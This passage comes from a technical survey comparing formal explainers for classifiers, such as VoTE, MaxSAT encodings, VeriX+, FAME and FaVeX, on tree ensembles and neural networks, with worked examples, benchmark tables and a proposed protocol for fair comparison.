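| Ranges, widening x₃ first | x₁ ≥ 1 and x₃ ≥ 2 | 37.5% |
| Linear condition | x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 | 50% |

The order in which the ranges are widened matters because widening one as far as possible can prevent the other from being widened. Rocha Filho and colleagues try to avoid this by widening each range only part of the way, then extending them all in a second pass. Izza and colleagues (2025) search for the ranges with the greatest possible coverage, which takes longer.

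The linear condition covers the most here, but such conditions are harder to read when they involve many features. Two explanations can also cover different parts of the space, with neither containing the other. They can still be ranked by volume, but volume weights all parts of the space equally, including parts where real inputs never occur.

Rocha Filho and colleagues use "coverage" for two other measures. The first is the number of rows in the dataset that satisfy an explanation. For the SVMs, this averaged 520 rows on the blood-transfusion dataset but only 1.02 on the ionosphere dataset, where most explanations covered only the input they explained. The second is the number of points, out of 100 artificial ones near the input, that satisfy the explanation. The points lie within 0.1 of the input on most datasets. On the two datasets with the most features, they lie within 0.001, because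 both methods might otherwise have covered none of them, so scores on those two can't be compared with the rest.

They also report the average **range width**, which is easier to compute than coverage but can hide large differences. In the example above, the two pairs of ranges have average widths of 60% and 63% of the full range, but one pair covers more than 1.5 times as much space as the other. With ten features, ranges that are each half the full width cover less than 0.1% of the space.

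### Why fidelity scores don't rank formal explainers

Heuristic explainers such as LIME and Anchors run a model on altered copies of an input and estimate which features matter. They do not prove that their explanations are correct, so researchers often measure fidelity, which is how well an explanation agrees with the model on a sample of inputs. When the explanation is a rule, one measure of fidelity is how often the model gives the predicted class to inputs that satisfy the rule.

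A correct formal explanation always scores 100% on fidelity because the proof guarantees it. All correct explainers would therefore tie, including one that fixed every feature. Rocha Filho and colleagues leave fidelity out of their tests for this reason.

Their argument assumes the program has no bugs. Izza and colleagues (2026) excluded PyXAI, another formal explainer, because an earlier validation study found that it can return incorrect or redundant explanations. A fidelity score would be a poor way to find such errors. If an explanation fails on one in a million of the inputs it covers, a random sample of 1,000 inputs would miss the problem 99.9% of the time.

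### What a shared test problem would need

The question put to an explainer is the simplest part of a benchmark to standardise. *ExplAIner* (2026) describes a query language for explanations and defines a problem as a model with one or more partial inputs, in which some values may be blank. The answer is another partial input that meets the query, or "No" if none exists. For an abductive explanation, the user supplies a complete input, and the explainer returns it with the unnecessary values blank.

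A shared suite would have to specify more than this, and more than a verification instance does:

| Part | Verification instance | Explanation instance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | a neural network | a neural network, a tree ensemble or another classifier |
| Inputs | a region | one input, plus the type and allowed range of each feature |
| Property | conditions on the outputs | the class to preserve and a rule for ties |
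| Task | prove or refute the property | find any sufficient set, a minimal one, a minimum one, or the widest ranges |
| Evidence | a counterexample if the property fails | evidence that the features suffice and, if claimed, that the set is minimal |

For a nearest-neighbour classifier, the model file would have to contain the stored examples, the number of neighbours to consult and the distance measure.

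The rule for ties can change which explanations are minimal. In the three-input example with full ranges, the lowest possible sum with a fixed is exactly 2, which counts as positive. If the classifier required a sum greater than 2, neither {a} nor {b, c} would be sufficient, and the minimal explanations would be {a, b} and {a, c}.

The organisers could check an explanation in two steps. The first is a verification query to determine whether the fixed features guarantee the prediction. This is as hard to check as any other "unsat" answer, so the suite would need a trusted verifier or a proof. The second step is to check that the explanation is minimal, using one counterexample from the explainer for each fixed feature to show that the prediction can change if that feature is also freed. For {b, c}, the points (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) are enough. An explanation with 500 pixels would need 500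 counterexamples, but running the model on them takes little time.

A claim that an explanation is minimum would need more evidence. The explainer could supply the groups of features it collected from counterexamples, and the checker would then confirm that no smaller set includes a feature from every group. This check can also be hard, but it doesn't require analyzing the whole model.

The suite could award points for sufficiency, size and proven minimality separately. An explainer that uses abstract interpretation would then get credit for a correct explanation even if loose bounds left an unnecessary feature in it, and an explainer with an exact solver would get extra credit for proving its explanation minimal.

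## Comparing explainers on tree ensembles

Tree ensembles allow a cleaner comparison than neural networks do between explainers based on abstract interpretation and those based on logic solvers. A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so it divides the input space into boxes and returns a fixed value in each. An ensemble adds up the values or votes of many trees, so its output is also fixed in each of a finite number of boxes. A method based on abstract interpretation can therefore keep splitting the input space until its bounds are exact, and a logic solver can represent the same model exactly. Given enough time, both answer every query correctly, so loose bounds don't make either method's explanations larger, and researchers can compare their speed directly.

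An explainer can also use either kind of oracle, because the deletion algorithm only uses the oracle to check whether each set of features is sufficient.

### An oracle that splits boxes

Törnblom, Karlsson and Nadjm-Tehrani (2023), in *Finding Minimum-Cost Explanations for Predictions made by Tree Ensembles*, built such an oracle on VoTE, an existing verifier for tree ensembles. In a revised version of the paper, Törnblom, Karlsson and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025) illustrate it with a small classifier that decides from an Android app's permissions whether the app is malware. Two of its three trees are enough to show the method:

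| Tree | Can the app send SMS? | Second permission checked | Value without it | Value with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | uninstall shortcuts | −0.58 | 0.06 |
| A | yes | install packages | −0.19 | 0.34 |
| B | no | uninstall shortcuts | −0.39 | 0.09 |
| B | yes | read contacts | 0.11 | −0.17 |

The classifier adds the two values and predicts malware if the sum is positive. For an app with all four permissions, the sum is 0.34 − 0.17 = 0.17, so the prediction is malware. Suppose we want to know whether this still holds if "send SMS" can be either yes or no and the other three permissions stay fixed. The oracle finds the lowest and highest value each tree can return, then adds them:

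| Send SMS | Tree A | Tree B | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes or no | 0.06 to 0.34 | −0.17 to 0.09 | −0.11 to 0.43 | undecided |
| no | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.15 | malware |
| yes | 0.34 | −0.17 | 0.17 | malware |

The first row is undecided because the bounds combine values that can't occur together. Tree A returns 0.06 only if the app can't send SMS, and tree B returns −0.17 only if it can. VoTE therefore picks a tree and splits the region along the boxes of that tree's leaves, which gives the other two rows. Both sums are positive, so the explanation doesn't need "send SMS".

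If a smaller region is still undecided, VoTE splits it along the leaves of another tree. Once it has split on every tree, each tree has a single possible value and the sum is exact, so VoTE always reaches an answer. This could take very long, because 50 trees with 16 leaves each allow 16⁵⁰ combinations. But most combinations are impossible, and VoTE stops splitting a region as soon as the bounds decide it.

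The deletion algorithm then tries the other permissions. Freeing "uninstall shortcuts" as well allows a sum of −0.97, and freeing "install packages" instead allows −0.36, so both stay fixed. "Read contacts" can be freed. The result, {uninstall shortcuts, install packages}, is minimal. If the algorithm tried "uninstall shortcuts" first, it would return {send SMS, install packages}.

### SAT and MaxSAT encodings

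Random forests that use majority voting suit a SAT solver because votes only need counting. Vidal and Ferry credit a 2021 paper by Yacine Izza and Joao Marques-Silva with encoding the trees' paths and the vote purely in propositional logic. In outline, each comparison, such as "age ≤ 30", becomes a true-or-false variable. Some clauses keep the comparisons consistent, so that "age ≤ 30" implies "age ≤ 50". Others link each path to its tree's vote, and a final constraint requires enough votes to change the prediction. If the solver finds no solution with the chosen features fixed, those features are sufficient for the prediction. The 2021 tests used forests of 100 trees with depths from three to eight.

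Boosted trees are harder to encode because their leaves hold decimal values instead of votes. A 2022 paper by Alexey Ignatiev and others used MaxSAT, in which the solver must satisfy the compulsory clauses and maximizes the total weight of the other clauses it satisfies. The compulsory clauses describe the trees and the fixed features, and the weights come from the leaf values. The solver looks for the input that most favours another class. In the malware example with only "send SMS" free, the lowest possible sum of leaf values is 0.15, so the prediction can't change.

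In 2025, Izza and colleagues extended this approach to an encoding for any tree ensemble, including random forests that add up probabilities instead of counting votes. They say their code for explaining such forests with MaxSAT has been public since November 2022.

### The test on minimal explanations

Törnblom and colleagues used the models and test scripts that Ignatiev's group had published with its MaxSAT explainer, XReason. This made the test fairer, since the developers of the new tool did not choose the problems. The 21 models are boosted trees trained with the XGBoost library, set to build 50 trees with a maximum depth of 3 or 4. The datasets have 7 to 60 features and 2 to 11 classes. Each has up to 200 predictions to explain, for a total of 3,665.

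There were two rivals, both part of XReason. One used the SMT solver Z3 and the other a MaxSAT solver. All three methods ran on the same desktop computer, using one processor core. The paper mentions no time limit for this test. The table gives the average number of seconds per minimal explanation for the four datasets that took the MaxSAT solver longest, and for two easier ones, as measured in 2025:

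| Dataset | Features | Classes | SMT | MaxSAT | VoTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| texture | 40 | 11 | 60.66 | 15.52 | 0.13 |
| pendigits | 16 | 10 | 280.71 | 10.61 | 0.08 |
| vowel | 13 | 11 | 30.17 | 7.95 | 0.02 |
| spambase | 57 | 2 | 2.87 | 6.20 | 0.03 |
| biodegradation | 41 | 2 | 2.12 | 1.55 | 0.01 |
| sonar | 60 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.42 | under 0.01 |

The number of classes seems to matter more than the number of features. A model with several classes has a separate ensemble for each class, and the oracle must compare the predicted class with all the others.

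Törnblom and colleagues describe the SMT solver as significantly slower than the MaxSAT solver. Its total time was longer, but its average time was lower on six of the 21 datasets, including spambase. The longer total came mainly from a few extreme cases. The SMT solver took 80 minutes to explain one pendigits prediction, while the MaxSAT solver never needed more than 19 seconds on that dataset.

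The researchers then retrained the models with a maximum depth of 6 to 8 and left out the SMT solver. The next table gives the total time for all predictions.

| Maximum depth | Published | MaxSAT | VoTE | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 2023 | 2.4 hours | 65 seconds | 132 |
| 3–4 | 2025 | 2.6 hours | 58 seconds | 157 |
| 6–8 | 2023 | 57 hours | 85 seconds | about 2,400 |
| 6–8 | 2025 | 56 hours | 81 seconds | about 2,500 |

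A few datasets make up most of these totals. On the shallower trees, the first four in the earlier table account for about 85% of the MaxSAT solver's explanation time. The speed-up is also smaller when we compare the worst cases. On texture, MaxSAT's slowest explanation took 27 seconds and VoTE's took about 1.4, a factor of 20.

Two complete oracles should return the same explanation if they try the features in the same order. VoTE and XReason's SMT version returned the same explanation for all but two predictions. In 2023 the researchers suspected that the SMT version was at fault because it treats the trees' numbers as exact real numbers. In 2025 they ran counterexamples through XGBoost and confirmed that both SMT explanations were wrong. XReason's MaxSAT version often returned different explanations, probably because it tried the features in another order.

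### Oracle, algorithm or programming language

All three methods use the deletion algorithm, so VoTE's speed advantage doesn't come from a better search. VoTE saves some queries by skipping features that no tree uses. This helps greatly on the promoters dataset, where the model uses one of 58 features, but all three methods were already fast there. On vowel and pendigits, the trees use every feature, and VoTE was still more than 100 times faster than MaxSAT.

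Most of VoTE's speed advantage on deep trees must come from how the oracle works, though the programming language could explain part of the difference. XReason calls its solvers through Python libraries, which may slow down every query. But a faster language would speed up explanations for shallow and deep trees by roughly the same factor, and the measured speed-up grew from 157 times to about 2,500 times. Doubling the maximum depth made the MaxSAT method 21.5 times slower and VoTE only 1.4 times slower.

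This doesn't mean that abstract interpretation is inherently faster than logic, because VoTE was built for tree ensembles, while Z3 and the MaxSAT solver are general tools that receive the trees as a long list of constraints. Törnblom and colleagues attribute large gains to tailoring solver algorithms to a narrower class of problems. A logic solver designed for trees might close much of the gap. To measure what the interval bounds contribute, one could run VoTE's splitting procedure without them, so that it tests a region only after using every tree. Neither version of the paper reports such a test.

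### Minimum explanations and m-MARCO

For minimum explanations, the researchers kept VoTE as the oracle and changed the search. They started from MARCO, an existing algorithm that finds every minimal explanation. A SAT solver selects a set of features to free that no earlier result has ruled out. If the oracle verifies that the prediction holds, MARCO frees as many further features as it can, and the features left fixed form a minimal explanation. If the prediction can change, MARCO reduces the set to a minimal group of features that can't all be free. Either result rules out many other sets.

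m-MARCO is a version of MARCO that searches for only one smallest explanation, so it skips any proposal that can't improve on the best one found. Suppose it has found {uninstall shortcuts, install packages} in the malware example. A smaller explanation would have to free three of the four features. But "install packages" can never be free, and "send SMS" and "uninstall shortcuts" can't both be free, so at most two features can be free and m-MARCO stops. MARCO would go on to find {send SMS, install packages}.

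For the 2025 version, Törnblom and colleagues tested m-MARCO on the 21 original models with a limit of one hour per prediction. They compared it with the minimum hitting set method, which is the search for minimum explanations described in the first section, and with a branch-and-bound search over sets of features.

| Search | Total hours | Oracle queries | Predictions solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| m-MARCO | 19.1 | 131 million | 99.97% |
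| Minimum hitting sets | 50.8 | 354 million | 99.79% |
| Branch and bound | 1,822 | 56 billion | 54.01% |

Here the speedup does come from the algorithm. All three searches used the same oracle, and m-MARCO was 2.7 times faster than the hitting-set search because it made 2.7 times fewer queries. Branch and bound is even slower than its total of 1,822 hours suggests, because most of that time went on predictions that it left unfinished after an hour.

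The search still needs a fast oracle to be practical. m-MARCO made about 36,000 queries per prediction, at roughly half a millisecond each. The minimum explanations averaged 19 seconds, although one spambase prediction was unsolved after an hour.

The 2025 paper also reports that m-MARCO was 27 times faster than MARCO, compared with twice as fast in the 2023 version. The main known change is a constraint that makes the SAT solver propose only sets large enough to beat the best explanation so far. Removing this constraint made m-MARCO 3.8 times slower, which would mean about 73 hours in total. The 2023 version took 297 hours and solved 94% of the predictions, so something else must account for the remaining factor of about four. The 2023 program analysed several predictions in parallel, which may have slowed each one down.

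The extra time can produce a much shorter explanation. On a larger malware classifier with 100 trees, deletion returned five permissions for an app that requested all of them, while m-MARCO returned two. Some predictions also have many minimal explanations (576,834 for one in the sonar dataset), so the first one that deletion finds may be far from the smallest.

### How certification tools are tested

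VoTE was a verifier before it became part of an explainer. Robustness and explanation queries both specify a box of inputs, so the same oracle can handle both. However, a tool's speed on one is a poor predictor of its speed on the other.

In a robustness test on trees, the radius determines how many thresholds an input can cross. If a pixel has the value 120, the nearest threshold is 100 and the radius is 5, that pixel can't change any tree's path. With a small radius, most trees can reach only one or two leaves, so splitting boxes is quick. But an explanation query can make every branch that tests a free feature reachable, so results from small-radius tests don't show how well a tool would work inside an explainer.

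Francesco Ranzato and Marco Zanella's verifier Silva, published in 2020, also uses boxes and is complete, meaning it can settle every query on a tree ensemble. They tested it on MNIST digits. A complete tool solves an instance by proving robustness or returning a counterexample. Mixed-integer programs, the usual exact baseline, often compute the smallest change that alters the prediction, which is harder because one answer settles the query for every radius. A fair comparison would give both tools the same yes-or-no question and time limit.

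Support vector machines need a different reading of "solved". For a linear one, no search is necessary. If the score is s, the weights are wᵢ and every feature can change by at most ε, then

lowest possible score = s − ε × Σ|wᵢ|

With s = 0.5, weights 2 and −1, and ε = 0.1, the lowest score is 0.2, so the prediction is robust. Linear models are too easy to verify to distinguish between exact tools. Support vector machines with polynomial or radial kernels, which allow curved boundaries between classes, are harder. Ranzato and Zanella tested an abstract-interpretation verifier for these on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. Its bounds can be inconclusive, so the share of inputs it proves robust is a lower limit on the true share. On tree ensembles, a complete verifier that finishes every query gives the exact share.

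### Most general explanations and the question of a retest

Izza and colleagues (2025) illustrate a most general explanation, one whose ranges have the greatest possible coverage, with a model that predicts a high risk of disease for people aged at least 60 who weigh at least 80 kg. Ages run from 20 to 80 and weights from 50 to 150 kg. For a patient aged 65 who weighs 85 kg, the only minimal explanation fixes both values.

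To widen the explanation, the method identifies changes that would alter the prediction. Any age below 60 or weight below 80 kg would alter it, so the explanation must exclude these values. The largest remaining ranges, 60 to 80 years and 80 to 150 kg, guarantee the prediction and cover 23% of the space of ages and weights.

On a real ensemble, the method has to search for these limits because it can't read them directly from the model. It proposes the largest ranges consistent with the results so far and uses an oracle to check whether the prediction holds throughout them. If it doesn't, the result rules out further ranges. Izza and colleagues tried two SAT encodings and an integer program for generating the proposals. Because the proposed ranges form a box, VoTE can do this check, and it can also supply a counterexample. However, Izza and colleagues used a logic-based oracle, so their study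 doesn't show whether VoTE would make the search faster.

The same group's 2026 study doesn't use an abstract-interpretation oracle either, so neither paper retests the advantage that Törnblom and colleagues reported in 2023. A 2025 rerun by Törnblom and colleagues gave almost the same speed-ups, which makes a measurement error unlikely. But it used the same 21 datasets and the MaxSAT method from 2022, so it doesn't show how VoTE compares with newer encodings. It also covered only boosted trees. Törnblom and colleagues list random forests as future work, so their results don't show whether VoTE would beat a SAT solver on majority votes, which are easier to encode.

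## Comparing explainers on neural networks

On neural networks, both kinds of oracle often leave some queries unanswered, so explainers can differ in the size of their explanations as well as in speed. On tree ensembles, both eventually answer every query.

### VeriX+: bounds for the order, a solver for the proofs

*VeriX* (Wu and Wu, 2022) applies the deletion algorithm to images, using a simple ranking of the pixels. It sets each pixel to zero or inverts it, measures how much the network's confidence changes, and tries to free the least sensitive pixels first. But the explanation only has to withstand changes within the radius ε, which are usually much smaller than the changes used for the ranking.

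*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX. To rank the pixels, VeriX+ lets each one vary within the radius while the others stay fixed, and computes a lower bound on the score of the predicted class. A high bound suggests that the pixel matters little, so VeriX+ tries to free it early. VeriX+ also combines abstract interpretation with logic, since it computes the bounds with intervals or CROWN and the proofs with Marabou, an SMT-based verifier.

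VeriX+ can also save queries by testing features in groups. Suppose there are 16 features and only the last one in the order is needed. VeriX+ frees features 1 to 8 with one query, finds that it can't free 9 to 16 together, frees 9 to 12, and continues halving. It finishes after 8 queries, while plain deletion takes 16. If all 16 features are needed, VeriX+ makes 23 queries. In both cases it returns the same explanation as plain deletion in the same order.

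Within each query, Marabou has to rule out the other classes one at a time. VeriX+ starts with the highest-scoring class among these, because the prediction is most likely to change to it, and ends the query as soon as Marabou fails to rule one out.

The next table shows the effect of each change on two small convolutional networks, one for MNIST and one for traffic signs. All rows except the first also use the ranking of classes. QuickXplain is an older search method that also tests the second half of a group when the first half fails.

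| Feature order | Search | MNIST: pixels | MNIST: seconds | Signs: pixels | Signs: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | one at a time | 105.7 | 439.2 | 569.0 | 1,897.6 |
| VeriX | halving | 105.7 | 46.3 | 569.0 | 394.0 |
| VeriX+ | halving | 100.8 | 42.0 | 355.8 | 251.0 |
| VeriX+ | QuickXplain | 100.6 | 47.4 | 355.3 | 330.1 |

Halving changes only the running time. The new order makes the traffic-sign explanations 37% smaller but hardly affects the MNIST ones. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) speculate in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, an earlier version of the paper, that the MNIST explanations were already close to the smallest possible, but they give no lower bound on size that could confirm this.

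If Marabou returns "unknown", VeriX+ keeps the feature. Its explanations are therefore only certain to be minimal if Marabou settled every query.

### How FAME frees many features at once

Boumazouza and colleagues' explainer, FAME, frees features in batches. As the first section showed, testing each feature separately can't justify freeing several together, so FAME uses linear bounds that remain valid when many features vary at once.

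Let k be the predicted class. For every other class i, CROWN produces a linear function Bᵢ such that

fᵢ(x′) − fₖ(x′) ≤ Bᵢ(x′)  for every x′ in the region

At the original input x, Bᵢ(x) is negative if the bounds are tight enough to be useful. The amount by which it lies below zero is the budget for class i. Freeing a feature j can use up part of this budget. If Wᵢⱼ is the feature's weight in Bᵢ and its value can range from lⱼ to uⱼ, the cost is at most

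cᵢⱼ = max { Wᵢⱼ(uⱼ − xⱼ), Wᵢⱼ(lⱼ − xⱼ) }

Because Bᵢ is linear, the costs of several features simply add up. The batch certificate for a set A of freed features is

Φ(A) = max over i ≠ k of [ Bᵢ(x) + sum of cᵢⱼ over all j in A ]

If Φ(A) is at most 0, no other class can score higher than the predicted one, although a tie is possible at exactly 0. The features outside A then form an explanation.

Boumazouza and colleagues illustrate this with three features, here called p, q and r, and two rival classes with budgets of 10 and 20:

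| Feature | Cost for class 1 (budget 10) | Cost for class 2 (budget 20) | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| q | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| r | 3 | 3 | 30% |

Freeing all three features would give totals of 12 for class 1 and 15 for class 2. The class 1 total exceeds its budget, so Φ = 2 and the certificate fails. FAME therefore frees features in order of their largest share, starting with r and then p. Together they give totals of 5 for class 1 and 11 for class 2, so Φ = −5. Freeing q as well would bring Φ back to 2, so q stays fixed and the explanation is {q}.

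Any other pair would also pass, so {p} and {r} are explanations too. The failed certificate for all three features doesn't prove that one of them must stay fixed, because the linear bounds may be too loose.

Finding the largest set of features to free within all the budgets is a knapsack problem, which a mixed-integer solver can solve exactly. In a single round on four networks, FAME's simple rule was 9 to 13 times faster than the exact solver and left at most about nine more features fixed. With only two classes, there is one budget, and freeing the features that use the least of it first is optimal for the given bounds.

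One round is often not enough, because bounds computed with every feature free to vary are loose. FAME therefore also computes bounds for regions in which at most m features can change at once, trying different values of m. After freeing a batch, it recalculates the bounds and looks for more features to free. Finally, it tests the remaining features one at a time with CROWN. The resulting explanation is minimal relative to the bounds.

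FAME still orders the features, although Boumazouza and colleagues say that it eliminates the need for a traversal order. The order for the batches isn't fixed, because FAME's rule updates its ranking of the features in each round. The final tests also have to take the remaining features in some order.

### FAME and VeriX+ on four networks

The main experiment uses a fully connected and a convolutional network for each of two datasets, MNIST and German traffic signs. The radius is 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for traffic signs. Both fully connected networks have only 20 hidden units, and the traffic-sign networks distinguish only the ten most common classes. All runs used a machine with an Apple M2 Pro processor and 16 GB of memory. The averages cover only the non-robust inputs among 100 per dataset, because a robust input needs no fixed features.

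| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280.16 in 13.87 s | 225.14 in 8.78 s | 224.41 in 13.72 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 159.78 in 56.72 s | 122.09 in 5.60 s | 113.53 in 33.75 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313.42 in 56.18 s | 332.74 in 5.26 s | 332.66 in 9.26 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338.28 in 185.03 s | 322.42 in 7.42 s | 322.42 in 138.12 s |

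Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME consistently produces smaller explanations than VeriX+. This is true of three of the four networks, but on the fully connected traffic-sign network the average size rose by 6%, from 313.42 to 332.66. FAME's speed advantage also depends on whether it runs alone. FAME alone was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks, by up to 25 times. When VeriX+ ran after FAME to make the explanations minimal, the total time on the fully connected MNIST network was nearly the same as for VeriX+ alone.

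The last column also helps explain the smaller sizes. FAME's freed features are safe to free together, so if VeriX+ tried them first, it would free all of them and then test the others, as the combined run does. If Marabou settles every query, the reduction from 280.16 to 224.41 therefore comes from the feature order, not from replacing Marabou with linear bounds.

On the fully connected traffic-sign network, a single round of batch freeing left 243.18 features fixed on average, while repeated rounds left 332.74. This is hard to explain, since further rounds should only free more features. The two averages may cover different inputs.

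The baseline raises a further doubt. Boumazouza and colleagues say they used the networks that the developers of VeriX+ had trained, with the same radii, but their results for VeriX+ differ greatly from the published ones:

| Network | VeriX+, Wu and colleagues | VeriX+, rerun by Boumazouza and colleagues | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 179.5 | 280.16 | 224.41 |
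| MNIST, convolutional | 100.8 | 159.78 | 113.53 |
| Signs, fully connected | 333.6 | 313.42 | 332.66 |
| Signs, convolutional | 355.8 | 338.28 | 322.42 |

FAME would do worse than the published figures on both MNIST networks and better on both traffic-sign networks, though by less than a pixel on one of the latter. The two groups may have explained different images. They also used different software to compute bounds, which can change the order, and Marabou may have left more queries unresolved on one of the machines.

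Averages for the same tool can vary even within one paper. Wu and colleagues report an average of 333.4 pixels for VeriX+ with QuickXplain on the fully connected traffic-sign network in one table and 251.6 in another, presumably because the tables cover different inputs. A difference of 5% or 6% between two tools therefore means little unless both explained the same images.

### Distance from minimality

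Boumazouza and colleagues define the distance from minimality as the number of features in FAME's explanation that the closest minimal explanation doesn't include. They report a distance of 44.21 for the fully connected MNIST network. But VeriX+ reduced the average explanation size by only 0.73, from 225.14 to 224.41, whereas removing 44 features would have reduced it to about 181.

The two figures measure different things. After FAME finishes, an adversarial attack frees each remaining feature in turn, together with all those already freed, and looks for a changed prediction. If the prediction changes, the feature has to stay. VeriX+ has to check the others, which are still undecided. The figure 44.21 appears in the results table under the heading "candidate-set", which suggests it is the number of undecided features. It is therefore an upper limit on the distance, and the number of features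 actually removed was much smaller.

Subtracting the undecided features from the total gives the number that the attack showed to be necessary:

| Network | Fixed by FAME | Shown necessary by the attack | Undecided | Removed by VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 225.14 | 180.93 | 44.21 | 0.73 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 122.09 | 18.00 | 104.09 | 8.56 |
| Signs, fully connected | 332.74 | 320.81 | 11.93 | 0.08 |
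| Signs, convolutional | 322.42 | 102.85 | 219.57 | 0.00 |

Loose bounds can't be the reason FAME's explanations are larger than VeriX+'s on the fully connected traffic-sign network. Even if VeriX+ had removed all the undecided features, an average of about 321 would remain, more than the 313 left when VeriX+ ran alone. If both averages cover the same inputs, FAME must have freed a less favourable set of features early on.

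The results for the convolutional traffic-sign network are less clear. VeriX+ took about 130 seconds per input to check about 220 undecided features and removed none. All of them may have been necessary, or Marabou may have timed out on many of them. Boumazouza and colleagues don't report how many queries Marabou left unresolved.

The exact check may be impossible on larger networks. Boumazouza and colleagues also tested a residual network from VNN-COMP that classifies CIFAR-10 images, using an A100 GPU. VeriX+ always timed out or ran out of memory. FAME's repeated rounds freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels in about 32 minutes, while a single round freed fewer than six. But the complete method, which includes the final one-by-one tests, freed an average of only 241. Those tests can't reduce the number of freed pixels, so the two averages may cover different inputs.

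Bounds from an incomplete verifier can settle most queries even when the final explanation has to be minimal. In a talk, Boumazouza (2025) reported an MNIST test in which an exact solver received only the queries that attacks and an incomplete verifier could not settle. Of 784 queries per image, the incomplete verifier settled 583 and attacks settled 58, which left 143 for the exact solver. The average time fell from 3,877 to 1,783 seconds, and the average explanation size stayed at 111.85 pixels. Freeing an average of 286 pixels in one initial batch cut the time further, to 496 seconds, with almost the same explanation size (110.93).

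### How a non-minimal explanation can be smaller

An explanation with an unnecessary feature can still be smaller than a minimal one. Take a classifier with four inputs between 0 and 1 that predicts "positive" when

3a + b + c + d ≥ 3

At the point (1, 1, 1, 1), the minimal explanations are {a} and {b, c, d}. If an explainer with an exact oracle tries to free a first, it succeeds, because the other three features add up to 3. It then has to keep b, c and d, so it returns a minimal explanation with three features.

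A second explainer uses an oracle whose lower bound is always 0.5 too low when any feature is free. It tries the features in the order d, c, b, a:

| Feature to free | True lowest sum | Oracle's bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 5 | 4.5 | freed |
| c | 4 | 3.5 | freed |
| b | 3 | 2.5 | kept |
| a | 1 | 0.5 | kept |

It returns {a, b}, which isn't minimal because b is unnecessary, but is smaller than {b, c, d}. The better order removed two features from the explanation, and the loose bound added only one back.

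The same seems to have happened on the convolutional MNIST network. FAME's explanations averaged 122 features, and VeriX+ could still remove about nine of them, while VeriX+ alone returned 160.

### Explaining a smaller version of the network

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) makes each query easier by shrinking the network. It merges hidden units that behave similarly in the region and widens the range of possible outputs to cover the error this introduces. Any set of features that is sufficient for the merged network is also sufficient for the original.

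In their simplified example, three hidden units have the ranges 3 to 5, 3 to 5 and 6 to 7. They feed into the score of the rival class with weights 2, 1 and 1, so that score lies between 15 and 22. Merging the units gives a single range of 3 to 7 and a total weight of 4, so the score lies between 12 and 28. The predicted class has a higher score, and its range widens too:

| Features fixed | Units merged | Rival class | Predicted class | Is the set sufficient? |
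|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | none | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | yes |
| 2 and 3 | all three | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | yes |
| 3 | all three | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | undecided |
| 3 | the first two | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | yes |

In the third row, the ranges overlap. The method then looks for a counterexample in the merged network and tries it on the original. If the original network's prediction changes, the feature stays in the explanation. Otherwise, the method separates some of the merged units and tries again. In the last row, separating one unit is enough.

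Bassan and colleagues compared this method with plain deletion on the original network, using CORA as the verifier for both. They set one time limit per dataset:

| Dataset | Time limit | Size, plain deletion | Size, merging | Time to finish, plain deletion | Time to finish, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 s | 408.7 | 204.4 | 208 s | 122 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 s | 448.7 | 308.2 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s |
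| Traffic signs | 10,000 s | 502.4 | 230.6 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

On MNIST and traffic signs, merging at least halved the average explanation size at the time limit. Bassan and colleagues prove that both methods reach the same explanation if they run to the end, so the difference in size reflects only how far each method had got. The gap is probably close to its widest at the time limit, because on all three datasets the limit falls shortly before the average time at which the merging method finishes.

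The study's plots of explanation size against time are more informative than the table because a reader can choose a time limit and see which method has the smaller explanation by then. Both methods start with every feature fixed and free more as they run, so the features still fixed at any moment form a valid explanation.

How many units to merge depends on the available time. After 100 seconds on MNIST, explanations averaged 507 features with only 10% of the units kept, because the bounds were too loose, and 373 with 90% kept, because the queries were slow. The best fixed choice, 50%, averaged 286 features, compared with 204 when the method adjusted the network during the run.

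The plain method in this test doesn't use the feature order or halving from VeriX+, so the results don't show whether merging units would beat VeriX+ or FAME.

### A fair protocol

A comparison should first give every tool the same problem, including the same trained model, because training alone can change explanation size considerably. Wu and colleagues trained two MNIST networks with the same structure, one normally and one on adversarial examples. Explanations for correctly classified images averaged 177 pixels on the normally trained network and 128 on the adversarially trained one.

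The allowed region must also match, including any limits on pixel values, and the authors should state whether a colour pixel counts as one feature or three.

Researchers comparing explainers should publish the list of inputs before running the tools and report the difference in explanation size for each input. Separate averages are hard to interpret because sizes vary so much in these tests. With merging, the standard deviation on traffic signs was 234 features, slightly more than the mean. Researchers also shouldn't use the results to decide which inputs to include. In a test on film reviews, Wu and colleagues left out reviews whose explanations contained 50 or more tokens, so the reported average of 15 covers only the shorter explanations.

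A comparison of search methods or oracles needs to use the same feature order for each. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) compares three search methods on a small traffic-sign network, using the same order and verifier. One of them is the paper's own explainer, FaVeX, which reuses work from earlier queries and switches from groups of features to single features when groups stop helping. All three methods returned explanations of 352.26 pixels on average, but plain deletion took 518 seconds, halving took 345 and FaVeX took 26.

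When FaVeX remained the search method and only the order changed, explanations averaged 737 pixels with the original VeriX order and 357 with the VeriX+ order. Order alone can therefore double the size of an explanation.

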